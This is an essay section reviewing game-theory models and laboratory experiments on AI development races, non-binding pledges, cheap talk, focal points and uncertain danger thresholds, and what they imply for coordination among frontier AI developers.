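*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Teams differ in capability, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. An "enmity" number measures how much each team would mind a rival's success. At the highest enmity, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

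At this level of enmity, with capability varying between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If every team knows every capability, the chance rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its safety to stay in front. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance of disaster to zero if they know neither capability and to 42% if they know both.

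Under this model, companies that keep announcing their progress make the race more dangerous, and gestures that reduce hostility make it safer. The result about information depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. A team that learns it has a close rival can cut its own precautions, but with no later round, it can't threaten to respond to what the rival does.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time. Each develops at a fixed speed until it stops for good, and the further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain threshold, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and then prefer to stop too. This argument also works with more than two firms. It doesn't require a promise, since the signal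 is the act of stopping.

If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become self-enforcing. Faster news rules that out but then tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. When each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, the outcome depends on trust. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria, and at high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. The model doesn't include messages, but they would probably matter most at intermediate trust, where the outcome depends on what each firm expects. Better monitoring can also backfire there, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may wait and see.

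A pause in training is usually reversible, and Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), allows for this. Two firms can change speed at any time while the level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leader is above that level. The firms can sustain a safe pace only if the risk is high enough. At intermediate risk, always racing is also stable, but at high risk it no longer is when both firms see everything. In one example with intermediate risk, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, after which both race again, gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit. Racing immediately would give it 0.3448, about 1.5% more, so it races.

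The analysis also covers the case where a firm can hide its internal progress until it deploys a model. In the middle range, a threat to race forever supports pacing only if the hidden period is short enough, and the limit depends heavily on the danger. With the profit and discounting figures from the same example, and a constant rate of disaster above the safe level, the longest hidden period that still supports pacing is about seven times as long at a rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. At 0.5 no hidden period is short enough, and at 1 or more any length works. But racing remains an equilibrium however short the hidden period is, so monitoring makes restraint possible without ensuring that firms choose it.

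Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the same knowledge of a rival's capability would make the race more dangerous. The results are compatible because knowledge supports restraint only if a firm can use it to respond to a breach. Companies that share capability results without agreeing on any response may be closer to the one-shot race.

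Firms could also cooperate in ways that are bad for everyone else. In part of the middle range, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safe level, and each earns more than it would by pacing. The firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so an arrangement that suits them both can still be too risky for the public.

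All of this depends on the players caring enough about avoiding disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two rival economies that each value their own capability minus some multiple of the other's. Their payoffs don't include disaster, so each cuts safety to the minimum and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Most of these models also have only two players, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that the real race may have more.

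### Models with pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pledges in a development race. Pairs of players from a population of 100 compete for a large prize, and over time players copy strategies that do well. Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and avoids a cost in every round, but it may lead to a disaster that wipes out the risk-taker's winnings.

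The risk of disaster determines which game developers are playing. With the paper's main figures and a 60% risk, two safe players average 51 per round each and two unsafe players about 31. An unsafe player gets about 61 against a safe one, while the safe player gets 0.6, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 75% risk, the unsafe player gets only about 38 against a safe one, less than it would get by being safe too, so the game is a stag hunt. Copying still tends to spread unsafe development in both cases.

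Before they race, players may pledge to develop safely. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and a player that breaks it loses speed as a penalty. Anyone may refuse to pledge and take risks without penalty. In the range where safety is better for the group but unattractive to each player, this arrangement makes safe behavior much more common. In the lower part of that range, the most successful players pledge, comply, punish partners who break the pledge, and develop unsafely if their partner refuses to pledge. Sanctions from an outside institution have a similar effect.

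The result depends on the sanctions. When punishing a cheater slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheater, some players pledge and then cheat. Han and colleagues describe the pledges as binding, so their model doesn't show that non-binding ones would work. They suggest that damage to a violator's public reputation could serve as the penalty. That would bring the model closer to AI developers' situation, if the damage outweighed the gain from cheating.

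*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) examines how cooperation spreads among AI researchers in groups such as laboratories. Each researcher either makes some sacrifice to follow a proposed norm or ignores it. If too few in a group follow it, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have. Researchers copy those who do better. Cooperation does best when groups are small, when researchers give up little to cooperate, when only a modest share of the group needs to cooperate, and when researchers believe failure would cause large losses.

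Group size matters because it affects how often one person's choice decides the outcome. Suppose at least half the group must cooperate, failure would on average take half of each member's resources, and everyone else is 50% likely to cooperate. One person's contribution then has a 31% chance of deciding the outcome in a group of six and an 18% chance in a group of 20. Contributing therefore saves that person an expected loss of about 16% of their resources in the smaller group and about 9% in the larger one, so a norm that requires giving up 10% is worth following only in the group of six.

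This is mildly encouraging for a standard among a handful of frontier developers, at least for its least demanding parts. LaCroix and Mohseni also warn that combining many proposals in one agreement may reduce its chances, which supports starting with formats and definitions. But they assume that people who say they will cooperate do so, and they treat whether non-binding signals are honest as a separate question. Repeated warnings could still help in their model by making failure seem worse, even if developers learned nothing about each other's intentions.

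*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) addresses honesty directly, using a conceptual framework rather than a single solved model. The senders are mainly AI developers, and the receivers are their competitors, employees, customers and regulators. Anything the receivers can observe may be a signal, including what a company leaves out. A signal is meaningful only to the extent that it correlates with the conduct it is supposed to indicate, so a statement of ethical commitment can't establish good intentions on its own.

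Repetition can therefore make a signal mean less. Buyers would soon notice if a "5 kg" bag of rice weighed 2 kg, but a seller could shrink a "bushel" a little at a time, waiting for buyers to adjust before shrinking it again. A company could do the same with a phrase such as "adequate safeguards", repeating it in every policy while requiring slightly less each time. A rule that names a specific test would be harder to weaken this way.

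Rosenstock also describes a model she built with Cailin O'Connor, in which players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can apologise after defecting. Apologies can sustain cooperation if they are costly or hard to fake, if the same players meet often enough, and if some players are willing to accept an apology at the start despite the risk. Apologies would make an agreement more durable than a grim trigger does, since one breach or false report need not end it. A developer that broke a commitment could make a costly apology by delaying its next release, but not by only issuing a statement.

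There is less theory on commitments that companies or governments keep renewing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements between countries to restrain AI development but does not solve the case of repeated renewal. It suggests that renewal could make agreement easier, because the parties would have more future cooperation to lose, and that false findings and private monitoring could make it harder. None of the models described here combines repeated non-binding statements with conduct that rivals observe late and imperfectly, which is roughly frontier developers' situation.

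## Laboratory experiments on focal points and messages

Economists have tested most of these situations on volunteers, usually students playing for small sums. An experimenter can fix the payoffs, decide who may speak to whom, and change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with AI developers. Experiments therefore give the clearest evidence on whether talk changes what people do, though the games are much simpler than the situation developers face.

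### Matching on an obvious option

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested Schelling's informal problems under controlled conditions. They asked one group of students to write down any number, any flower and so on, and paid another group for writing the same thing as a partner they couldn't talk to. In the first group, no more than about one person in nine wrote any one number, but about 40% of the second group wrote 1. About a third of the first group wrote "rose", compared with two-thirds of the second. People who want to match seem to look for an answer that others will also look for, even if it isn't the first that comes to mind.

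People trying to coordinate can favor an option that stands out over better ones that look alike. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) describes a game in which two players tried to choose the same option. Three options were worth 10 each, with no labels to tell them apart, and a fourth was worth 9. The most common choice was the 9, since a player who chooses a 10 has to guess which of the three the other player will choose. Developers could similarly pass over several good but similar drafts of a safety standard for a slightly worse one that everybody can identify.

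Economists disagree about how people coordinate on focal points. One explanation is that each player assumes the partner will choose at random and picks the best reply. Another, called team reasoning, is that each player asks "What should we do?" and then does their part. Bardsley and Ule tested the two explanations with a game in which both players named a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers matched, each player won that amount. If not, each lost the larger of the two. Someone who expected a random partner should say 2 or 3, while a team reasoner should say 10. Team reasoning fitted the most common behaviour, although some players' choices fitted neither explanation.

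The players in these games all wanted the same thing, so the question "What should we do?" had an answer. Rival companies that each want their own evaluation suite to become the standard may not ask that question.

### When each player prefers a different option

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested how well an obvious label works when players disagree slightly about which option is best. They asked people to imagine playing with a randomly chosen University of Chicago student. Each player would choose between the Sears Tower, then the city's most famous building, and the AT&T Building across the street. The players would win money only if they chose the same building.

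When both buildings paid each player $100, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. Two people drawn at random from this group would have met 82% of the time. Crawford and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that one player would get $101 at one building and $100 at the other, and the partner would get the reverse. Only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. If players in both roles chose it at about that rate, two of them would meet 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if they had tossed coins.

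The extra dollar was tiny compared with the $100 both players lost by failing to meet, and the Sears Tower was as famous as before. Each player should presumably have gone there, even if that gave the partner the extra dollar. But the dollar gave them a second way to think about the problem, and they could no longer be sure which way the other was thinking.

People may not have taken the skyscraper game seriously, because nobody won real money in it. Crawford and colleagues also ran a version for cash, in which students in a class chose between X and Y and were paid if their choices matched. In the symmetric treatment, a match paid both students $5. In one of the asymmetric treatments, it paid one student $5 and the other $6, with X favouring one student and Y the other. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) report in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* that payoff differences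 as small as 2% in the Crawford experiments made people match less often than if they had chosen at random.

People can do worse than chance if both sides give way. For example, I might choose your favourite option because I expect you to insist on it, while you choose mine for the same reason. We then fail to match and both get nothing. If 70% of people on each side give way, or if 70% on each side insist, they match only 42% of the time. Crawford and colleagues explained their results partly with a model of this kind, called level-k thinking, in which people reason only a step or two ahead of a partner they assume is less sophisticated. In their model, labels affect a player's choice only when the payoffs leave that player indifferent.

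Isoni and colleagues considered that conclusion too extreme. In their experiment, labels lost most of their effect, but not all of it. They recruited 118 students at the University of East Anglia. Each pair saw a table on a screen with two discs on it, and each player claimed the disc or discs they wanted. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In half the games, one disc lay nearer to each player, which suggested the obvious rule of taking the nearer one. In the other half, both discs were equally far from both players. Each student played 30 games without learning any results in between, and then received the winnings from one of them. Payments averaged £11.26, including £5 for turning up.

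The experimenters varied the discs' value and how much the players knew about it. The table shows the share of all possible student pairings that would have avoided a clash.

| Values of the discs | What players knew | One disc nearer to each | Discs equally far |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 and £10 | Everything | 80% | 48% |
| £10 and £11, both players preferring the same disc | Everything | 58% | 47% |
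| Large difference, both players preferring the same disc | Everything | 52% | 47% |
| £10 and £11 | Only their own values | 52% | 48% |
| Large difference | Only their own values | 51% | 47% |
| £10 and £11 | Nobody's exact values | 64% | 50% |
| Large difference | Nobody's exact values | 62% | 46% |

A £1 difference between the discs removed about two-thirds of the benefit of having an obvious rule. In the £10 and £11 game, only 42% of the students who claimed a single disc claimed the more valuable one. The majority left it to their partner, who often did the same, so greed doesn't explain the loss. When the difference was large, 54% claimed the more valuable disc.

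The fourth and fifth rows come closest to the position of AI developers, who have a fair idea of what a test or safeguard would cost them but can only guess what it would cost a rival. Players did slightly worse in these games than in the ones with full information. Isoni and colleagues had expected them to do better, since a conflict that players can't see might not distract them. Players couldn't use their private information to coordinate, but it still influenced their choices. When the difference in value was large, 82% of single-disc claims were for the disc worth more to the person claiming it.

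Players did better when they didn't know their own values. This suggests that developers would do better to agree on a test before any of them knows how its next model will score. But agreement in those games still fell well short of 80%, and a company that has run similar tests for years can usually predict which version would suit it.

Players who prefer different options can also settle on a compromise. Isoni and colleagues report results from Faillo and colleagues' three-option games, in which matching on the first option paid the two players 10 and 9, and matching on the second paid them 9 and 10. When the third option paid 9 to each, 69% of people chose it. When it paid 9 to one player and 8 to the other, only 5.6% did. In the first game, the compromise paid each player as much as conceding to the other would have. A test suite from an outside laboratory might attract developers for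 the same reason, provided that each could see it was no worse for them than adopting a rival's suite. An outside suite might get almost no support if it left one company worse off than a rival's suite would, even if it were the fairest on offer by some other measure.

These results weaken the hope that frontier developers will converge on a standard because it is the obvious one. Unlike developers, though, the participants couldn't speak to each other.

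### Pairs and larger groups

In the experiments so far, each player had only one partner to worry about. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), studied what happens with more. In their minimum-effort game every player chooses a number from 1 to 7, which one can think of as a level of care. Everyone's payment depends on the lowest number anyone chose:

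payment = $0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) − $0.10 × (own choice).

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1, but a player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. This is a stag hunt with seven levels, and the same level is best for every player.

The experimenters put 107 students into seven groups of 14 to 16. The groups played ten rounds without talking and learned the lowest choice after each round. In the first round, 31% of players chose 7 and only two players chose 1. Players who had chosen high numbers saw that they were paying for care that helped nobody, and chose lower ones. Within a few rounds the lowest choice was 1 in every group, and by the tenth round 72% of players were choosing 1. When the same researchers put people into fixed pairs, most pairs reached 7.

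The confidence calculation from the section on costless messages shows why group size matters so much. Suppose a player thinks each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least 50%. In a pair, the player needs to be 50% confident in one person. In a group of six, the player needs to be 87% confident in each of the five others. In a group of 15, the player needs to be about 95% confident in each of the 14 others, and very few people are that sure of a stranger.

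A player can also teach a fixed partner to choose higher numbers. Someone who chooses 7 while their partner chooses 3 loses some money in that round but shows that they are willing to choose 7, and if the partner follows, both gain from then on. In a group of 15, one person can't raise the minimum by example, because 14 others would have to follow.

The number of frontier developers falls between these extremes. Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, had groups of four play a game of the same type, with one player choosing publicly before the others. They note that groups typically struggle to reach the better outcomes in such games. A public first move helped but was far from guaranteeing success. A developer that openly adopts a strict safeguard before its rivals is making a similar move, though its rivals would find it harder to check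 than the players did.

The comparison holds only for standards that can fail because of one weak member. One example may be preventing the theft of a dangerous capability that several companies have, since a thief needs to steal it from only one of them.

### One speaker or two

Messages can help with both of these problems, but who should speak depends on the game. Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross showed this in two experiments, *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989) and *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). Students played many times against changing, anonymous partners for points that gave them chances of winning a small cash prize. In some treatments, they could make a non-binding announcement of what they intended to do before choosing.

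In the battle of the sexes, one player earned 600 points and the other 200 if their choices matched, and both earned nothing if they didn't. In the stag hunt, the cautious choice earned 800 points whatever the partner did, while the risky choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise. A player should therefore take the risk only if the partner is at least 80% likely to take it too.

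| Who could make an announcement | Battle of the sexes: players matched | Stag hunt: both took the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Under half the time | 0% |
| One player | 95% | 53% |
| Both players at once | 55% | 91% |

Letting only one player make an announcement almost solved the coordination problem in the battle of the sexes. The speaker nearly always announced their own favourite, and the listener went along with it, accepting 200 points instead of nothing. When both players made announcements at once, they usually named different favourites and still had to guess what the other would choose. Three rounds of simultaneous announcements raised the rate of matching only to about 63%.

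These rates are still better than theory predicts. In the earlier example of the evaluation suites, where the payoffs were 3 and 2, Farrell's method gave a 70% chance of a match after one round. With payoffs of 600 and 200, the players have more to gain from getting their preferred outcome, and the same calculation gives 49% after one round and just under 50% after three. Real people seem slightly more willing to concede than the players in the model, but not enough to make simultaneous announcements a good method.

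In the stag hunt, the players had no conflict of interest, but each was unsure what the other would do. When only one player made an announcement, it reassured the listener, but the speaker still had to wonder whether the listener believed it, and quite often one of the two played safe. When both announced that they would take the risk, each had some reassurance, and they nearly always went ahead.

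Developers trying to choose among their own evaluation suites would therefore do better if one of them, or a standards body, made the first proposal and the rest responded. They would have to settle who speaks first, and each would want that role, since the speaker in the experiment got three times as much as the listener. For a joint delay, a statement from one company would be much less useful than statements from all of them. A single public message that contains both a preferred metric and an offer to slow down combines two problems that need different procedures.

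### Promises that serve the speaker

A cautious player in the stag hunt had nothing to gain by lying, so the 91% result there isn't evidence against Aumann's objection. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested the objection with the two nearly identical games described earlier. Without messages, play settled on the cautious outcome, as it had for Cooper and his colleagues. Messages moved people towards the better outcome, but less so in the game where a cautious player could profit from a lie. The three economists took this as support for Aumann.

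Charness got a more hopeful result with a similar game and only one sender. When senders wrote their message before choosing, listeners generally believed a promise to take the risk, and senders usually kept it. As Farrell had expected, messages helped much less when senders chose first.

Timing alone can't explain why messages had less effect in Clark and colleagues' experiment than in Charness's, because Clark and colleagues' players also spoke before they chose. The experiments also differed in their payoffs and in the number of senders, with two in Clark and colleagues' and one in Charness's. The safest conclusion seems to be that people believe self-serving promises more often than Aumann's argument allows, but that the temptation to lie still makes those promises less effective.

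Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann extended the question to larger groups, of nine players, in *The Effects of Costless Pre-Play Communication* (2007). The payoffs were like those of Van Huyck and his colleagues. In one version everyone's payment depended on the lowest choice in the group, and in another on the middle one. Before each round, every player sent a message naming a number from 1 to 7, and everyone could see the group's messages. Groups with messages moved towards the best outcome far more often than groups without them. Messages worked more reliably when payment depended on the middle choice, because one doubtful player's low choice then had little effect.

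The result shows that players can coordinate despite doubts about eight other people if everyone sends a message and everyone sees the messages. It is weaker evidence about AI developers, because a developer that plans to release early has a reason to promise a delay. In a minimum-effort game of this kind, a player who chooses 1 earns the same whatever the others do, so that player has no reason to promise a 7 and the messages are easy to believe.

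El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, had four language-model agents play a stag hunt for five rounds, each announcing one word before each choice. Hunting hare always earned 3, while hunting the stag earned 10 if all four did so and nothing otherwise. In one condition, a fixed script replaced one of the agents, always announcing "stag" and always hunting hare. Over 20 trials, the other three agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round but only 43% in the second. Because the script made group success impossible, only the speed of this fall is informative. The result is weak evidence about companies, because the players were mainly models released in 2024, told to maximise their own score, and small changes of wording altered their behaviour drastically. All four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds when told that they could see only their neighbours' messages, but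 in every round when the same restriction applied and they were not told. Models may also coordinate differently from people. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found that models rely on cues such as the order of the options and often miss cultural ones.

### Carrying the results over to companies

None of the percentages would hold for frontier developers. The differences between treatments are more useful, as long as whatever caused them is also present among companies.

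The most obvious objection to these experiments is that the stakes are small. A student who fails to match a partner loses a few pounds, while a company that guesses wrong about its rivals could lose billions, so companies might think harder and coordinate better. *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) tested the effect of larger prizes. They increased matching on the obvious label when the players' interests agreed, but made no difference when each player preferred a different option. Even the larger prizes were tiny by a company's standards, but the result gives no reason to expect that more money would prevent the failure in the skyscraper game.

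In most of these games, how confident a player must be that others will join depends on the ratio of the loss from acting alone to the gain from acting together, so multiplying every payoff by a billion would not change it. This ratio may well be worse for developers. A subject who took the risk alone lost one round's earnings and met a new partner a few minutes later, whereas a company that delays alone could lose customers for good.

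Companies have some advantages over the students, too. They can talk at length, write conditions into an agreement and take months over a decision that a student makes in a minute. They also know one another and expect to meet again, unlike the anonymous partners in most of these experiments. Van Huyck's results with fixed pairs suggest this helps, at least when there are very few players.

In most of the experiments, subjects knew everyone's payoffs, so they failed to coordinate because they mispredicted each other, not because they disagreed about what cooperation was worth. AI developers do disagree about how dangerous their models are and how much a delay would reduce the danger. A company that thinks the danger is slight may see a prisoner's dilemma where its rival sees a stag hunt, and exchanging promises won't remove that disagreement. The next section covers experiments in which the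 point at which danger begins is itself uncertain.

It is also easy to tell what a player chose in the laboratory. The player picks X or Y, the computer records it, and usually everyone soon learns the result. But a developer can announce that it is delaying a model and continue to train it, or run the agreed test with little effort to draw out the model's capabilities. Even rivals that find out may disagree about whether it broke its word. Messages in the laboratory worked best when "I will take the risk" could mean only one thing, so developers would need to define their promises as clearly before they could expect a comparable effect.

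## Experiments with repeated polls and pledges

In most of the experiments described so far, players made one announcement about one choice. Asking AI developers every few months which safety rules they favour would be more like polling voters before an election.

### Polls before an election

Suppose 14 people vote for one of three candidates, and whoever gets the most votes wins. Four people like A best and B almost as much, four like B best and A almost as much, and six want C. If everyone votes for their favourite, C wins with six votes, even though the other eight voters like C least. Those eight can beat C only if enough of them vote for the same candidate. If three of B's supporters switch to A, A wins by seven votes to six. If two of B's supporters switch to A while two of A's switch to B, C still wins.

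In the early 1990s, four economists ran elections of this type and paid subjects according to who won, so everyone knew what everyone else wanted. Non-binding polls before the vote significantly reduced how often the disliked candidate won. The majority needed a way to choose between A and B, and a poll provides one as soon as it shows either slightly ahead. If A leads, B's supporters can expect one another to move to A, which gives each of them a reason to do so. The polls can't have helped by revealing preferences, which were already public. Even the order of names seems to have helped, since the winner was usually the majority candidate listed first on the ballot.

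Past results could also help developers coordinate. When a group voted repeatedly, the majority used earlier elections to settle on one of its two candidates. With polls, the two candidates often took turns winning, so each half of the majority sometimes got its preferred candidate. Developers might divide up standards similarly, adopting one company's test for biological risk and another's for cyberattacks.

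Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1996) compared three voting rules in a follow-up, *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*. The disliked candidate still won occasionally, with or without polls, and voters seemed to answer the polls strategically. By the end of a series, most votes in a group fitted a single equilibrium, which varied with the group and the voting rule. Repetition can therefore lead a group to a stable convention, but different groups may settle on different ones.

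### Pledges towards a known target

Voters who switched from B to A gave up very little, because they liked both. Keeping a pledge towards a shared target usually means giving up more. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, had groups of six play ten rounds of a game in which they risked losing money unless their total contributions reached a known target. For the first three rounds, the computer made three players contribute as much as possible and the other three contribute nothing, which left the second three richer. In one version, the players then chose for themselves, and the rich ones went on contributing much less than the poor ones. In another, they also announced in rounds 4 and 7 how much they intended to contribute by the end.

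Tavoni and colleagues found that inequality made groups less likely to reach the target, but that the announcements greatly improved their chances. In successful groups, rich players signalled early that they would make up the difference, and poor players trusted them to do it.

The announcements may have mattered most when players had to settle who would pay more. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that announcing intentions did not change average contributions when everyone started with the same amount. But averages can be misleading in a game like this, because a group that misses the target by a small amount faces the same loss as one that misses it by a lot. Better coordination can therefore help a group avoid that loss without making it more generous.

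Later experiments had mixed results on how much inequality matters. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* reports lower success rates when players had unequal amounts to spend, particularly in the first few rounds, when many groups gave too much or too little. But in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, all 50 groups reached the target, whether or not their members started with equal amounts. The groups gave more than necessary in the early rounds and stopped once they had reached the target. Differences in wealth between developers therefore needn't prevent an agreement, and a richer company could probably help by offering early to pay more than an equal share of a common testing programme.

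### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The groups in Tavoni's experiment knew how much they had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, which were not binding.

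When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 83% proposed exactly that total, and the most common contribution was an equal share of 15 chips. Eight of the ten groups succeeded, and 98% of players gave at least as much as they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, one person gave far less than they had pledged.

In another treatment, players knew only that the threshold was equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 200. All ten groups failed, and only one contributed enough to have any chance of success, a 7% chance. Players pledged slightly more than before, 15.8 chips on average instead of 14.7, but gave only about half of what they pledged. Of the 100 players, 82 gave less than they pledged.

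The players' incentives explain much of the difference. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players contribute 135 chips between them. The tenth can contribute the remaining 15 for €6 and avoid a €15 loss. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the risk of that loss by at most one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05 return, a player gets back at most €0.20 for contributing a chip that costs €1. The ten players together get back up to €2, so the group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player gains by keeping the expensive chips. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, and the pledges lose most of their value.

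Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect. When players knew the threshold but knew only that they stood to lose between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded.

Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in a second experiment, published in 2014. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports the results. The middle column below, calculated from the game's payoffs, shows how much a player gets back from a €1 chip once the group's total has reached the uncertain range.

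| Where the threshold could be | Buyer's return on a €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | – | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

An expensive chip pays for itself only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. Cutting the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty but saved no groups, while cutting it to 10 saved four out of ten.

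Players can tolerate a wider threshold range when they have more to lose. If the loss were €150 and nothing else changed, an expensive chip would be worth buying even when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. A developer that thought a disaster would destroy the company should therefore be willing to pay for safeguards with only a vague idea of where the danger begins, while one that expected a temporary scandal would need a much more precise estimate.

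### A second round of pledges, or better information

In both of those experiments, players pledged once and contributed once. Hurlstone and colleagues had groups of six contribute over ten rounds. Each player started with $40, and everyone would lose 90% of what they had left if the group's total contributions fell below a threshold. Players made proposals and pledges before the first round and again before the sixth. Just before the second set of pledges, some groups unexpectedly received better information about the threshold.

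| What players knew about the threshold | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The second pledges barely differed from the first. In the groups that got no new information, contributions declined over the ten rounds, and the decline became steeper after the second set of pledges. Groups that learned the threshold was between $108 and $132 contributed significantly more in the second half than groups that got no new information. Since all the groups had pledged twice, the difference came from the better information. The increase in the chance of avoiding the loss, from 42% to 61%, was not statistically significant, but each treatment had only ten groups.

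This is the best evidence here that knowing where the danger begins matters more than pledging again. It doesn't settle the question, because Hurlstone and colleagues didn't vary the number of pledges while keeping the information the same. Comparing the 42% in their uncertain groups with the near-certain failure of Barrett and Dannenberg's also tells us little about repetition, because the first dollar reduced the risk in Hurlstone and colleagues' longer game, whereas the first 100 chips didn't reduce it at all in Barrett and Dannenberg's.

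Groups with the most precise warning also tended to aim for $120, the middle of the range. That left them with a 50% chance of disaster, which another $2 from each player would have removed. People can coordinate well on a number that stands out even when it isn't safe.

### What review does to pledges and to contributions

Under pledge and review, parties announce their own targets and periodically compare results, without penalties. The Paris Agreement on climate change works roughly this way. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested the idea with 195 students in groups of five. A group that contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips was certain to suffer a loss. Above 50, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero only if the group contributed all 100. The players set a group target, made individual pledges and then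 contributed in two stages.

Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw the average grades. The grades came after the pledges in one treatment, between the two contribution stages in another, and after all the contributions in a third.

Groups set significantly higher targets than they did without review when the review came either before or after all the contributions, and players pledged somewhat more in all three review treatments. Review raised pledges mostly by raising targets, since players in groups with higher targets tended to pledge more.

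The review had much less effect on what people gave. Contributions did not rise significantly when players graded one another before contributing or halfway through. When the review came at the end, contributions were 19% higher than without any review, and the average risk of disaster fell from 84% to 62%. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the result was only borderline statistically significant, and contributions in these groups ranged widely, from 25 to 95 chips.

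The grades show why a review needs to cover conduct. When players had seen only pledges, those who pledged more got better grades. When they had also seen the contributions, players who had pledged more got worse grades than others who had contributed the same amount, because many people who had pledged a lot gave little. A review of developers' published policies alone would be like the early review, and could reward the companies that promise most.

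High pledges seemed necessary for success but did not ensure it. The six least successful groups pledged about 75 of their 100 chips on average, then contributed 50 or fewer. One or two players who gave little in the first stage could ruin the result, partly because others responded by giving less in the second.

### Promises people keep because they ask for little

The game in the 2016 experiment ended soon after the review, so players had little chance to respond to their grades. Del Ponte and colleagues studied pledges that people renewed, using groups of three over 18 rounds. In each round, players chose how much to produce. Producing more earned a player more but raised everyone's risk of losing that round's earnings. The group would have done best if each member produced 19.2 units, while purely selfish players would each produce 25.8.

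After three rounds without pledges, some groups voted on production limits for the next three rounds, and each player then decided whether to promise to stay within them. They repeated this process five times. Players promised 85% of the time, and those who promised stayed within their limits 90% of the time. But average production was 23.6 units, compared with 23.5 in groups that made no pledges.

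Players kept their pledges easily because the pledges were weak. The average pledged limit was 25.4 units, more than players produced without an agreement, and only a third of pledges were lower than the player's own production in the first three rounds. Fines for exceeding a pledge raised compliance to 98% but didn't reduce production, since players could avoid them by choosing a high limit or staying out of the agreement. A public reputation ranking didn't reduce production either.

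The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment mostly broke their promises, while those in Del Ponte's mostly did what they would have done anyway. Kept promises are therefore weak evidence that a pledge changed anyone's conduct. Judging a developer's safety policy also requires knowing what testing and safeguards the company would have used without it.

Del Ponte and colleagues review several other experiments in which non-binding pledges failed to increase contributions, and one in which they helped only temporarily. They also cite evidence that free conversation improves cooperation in social dilemmas, so pledges may fail partly because they reduce communication to a number.

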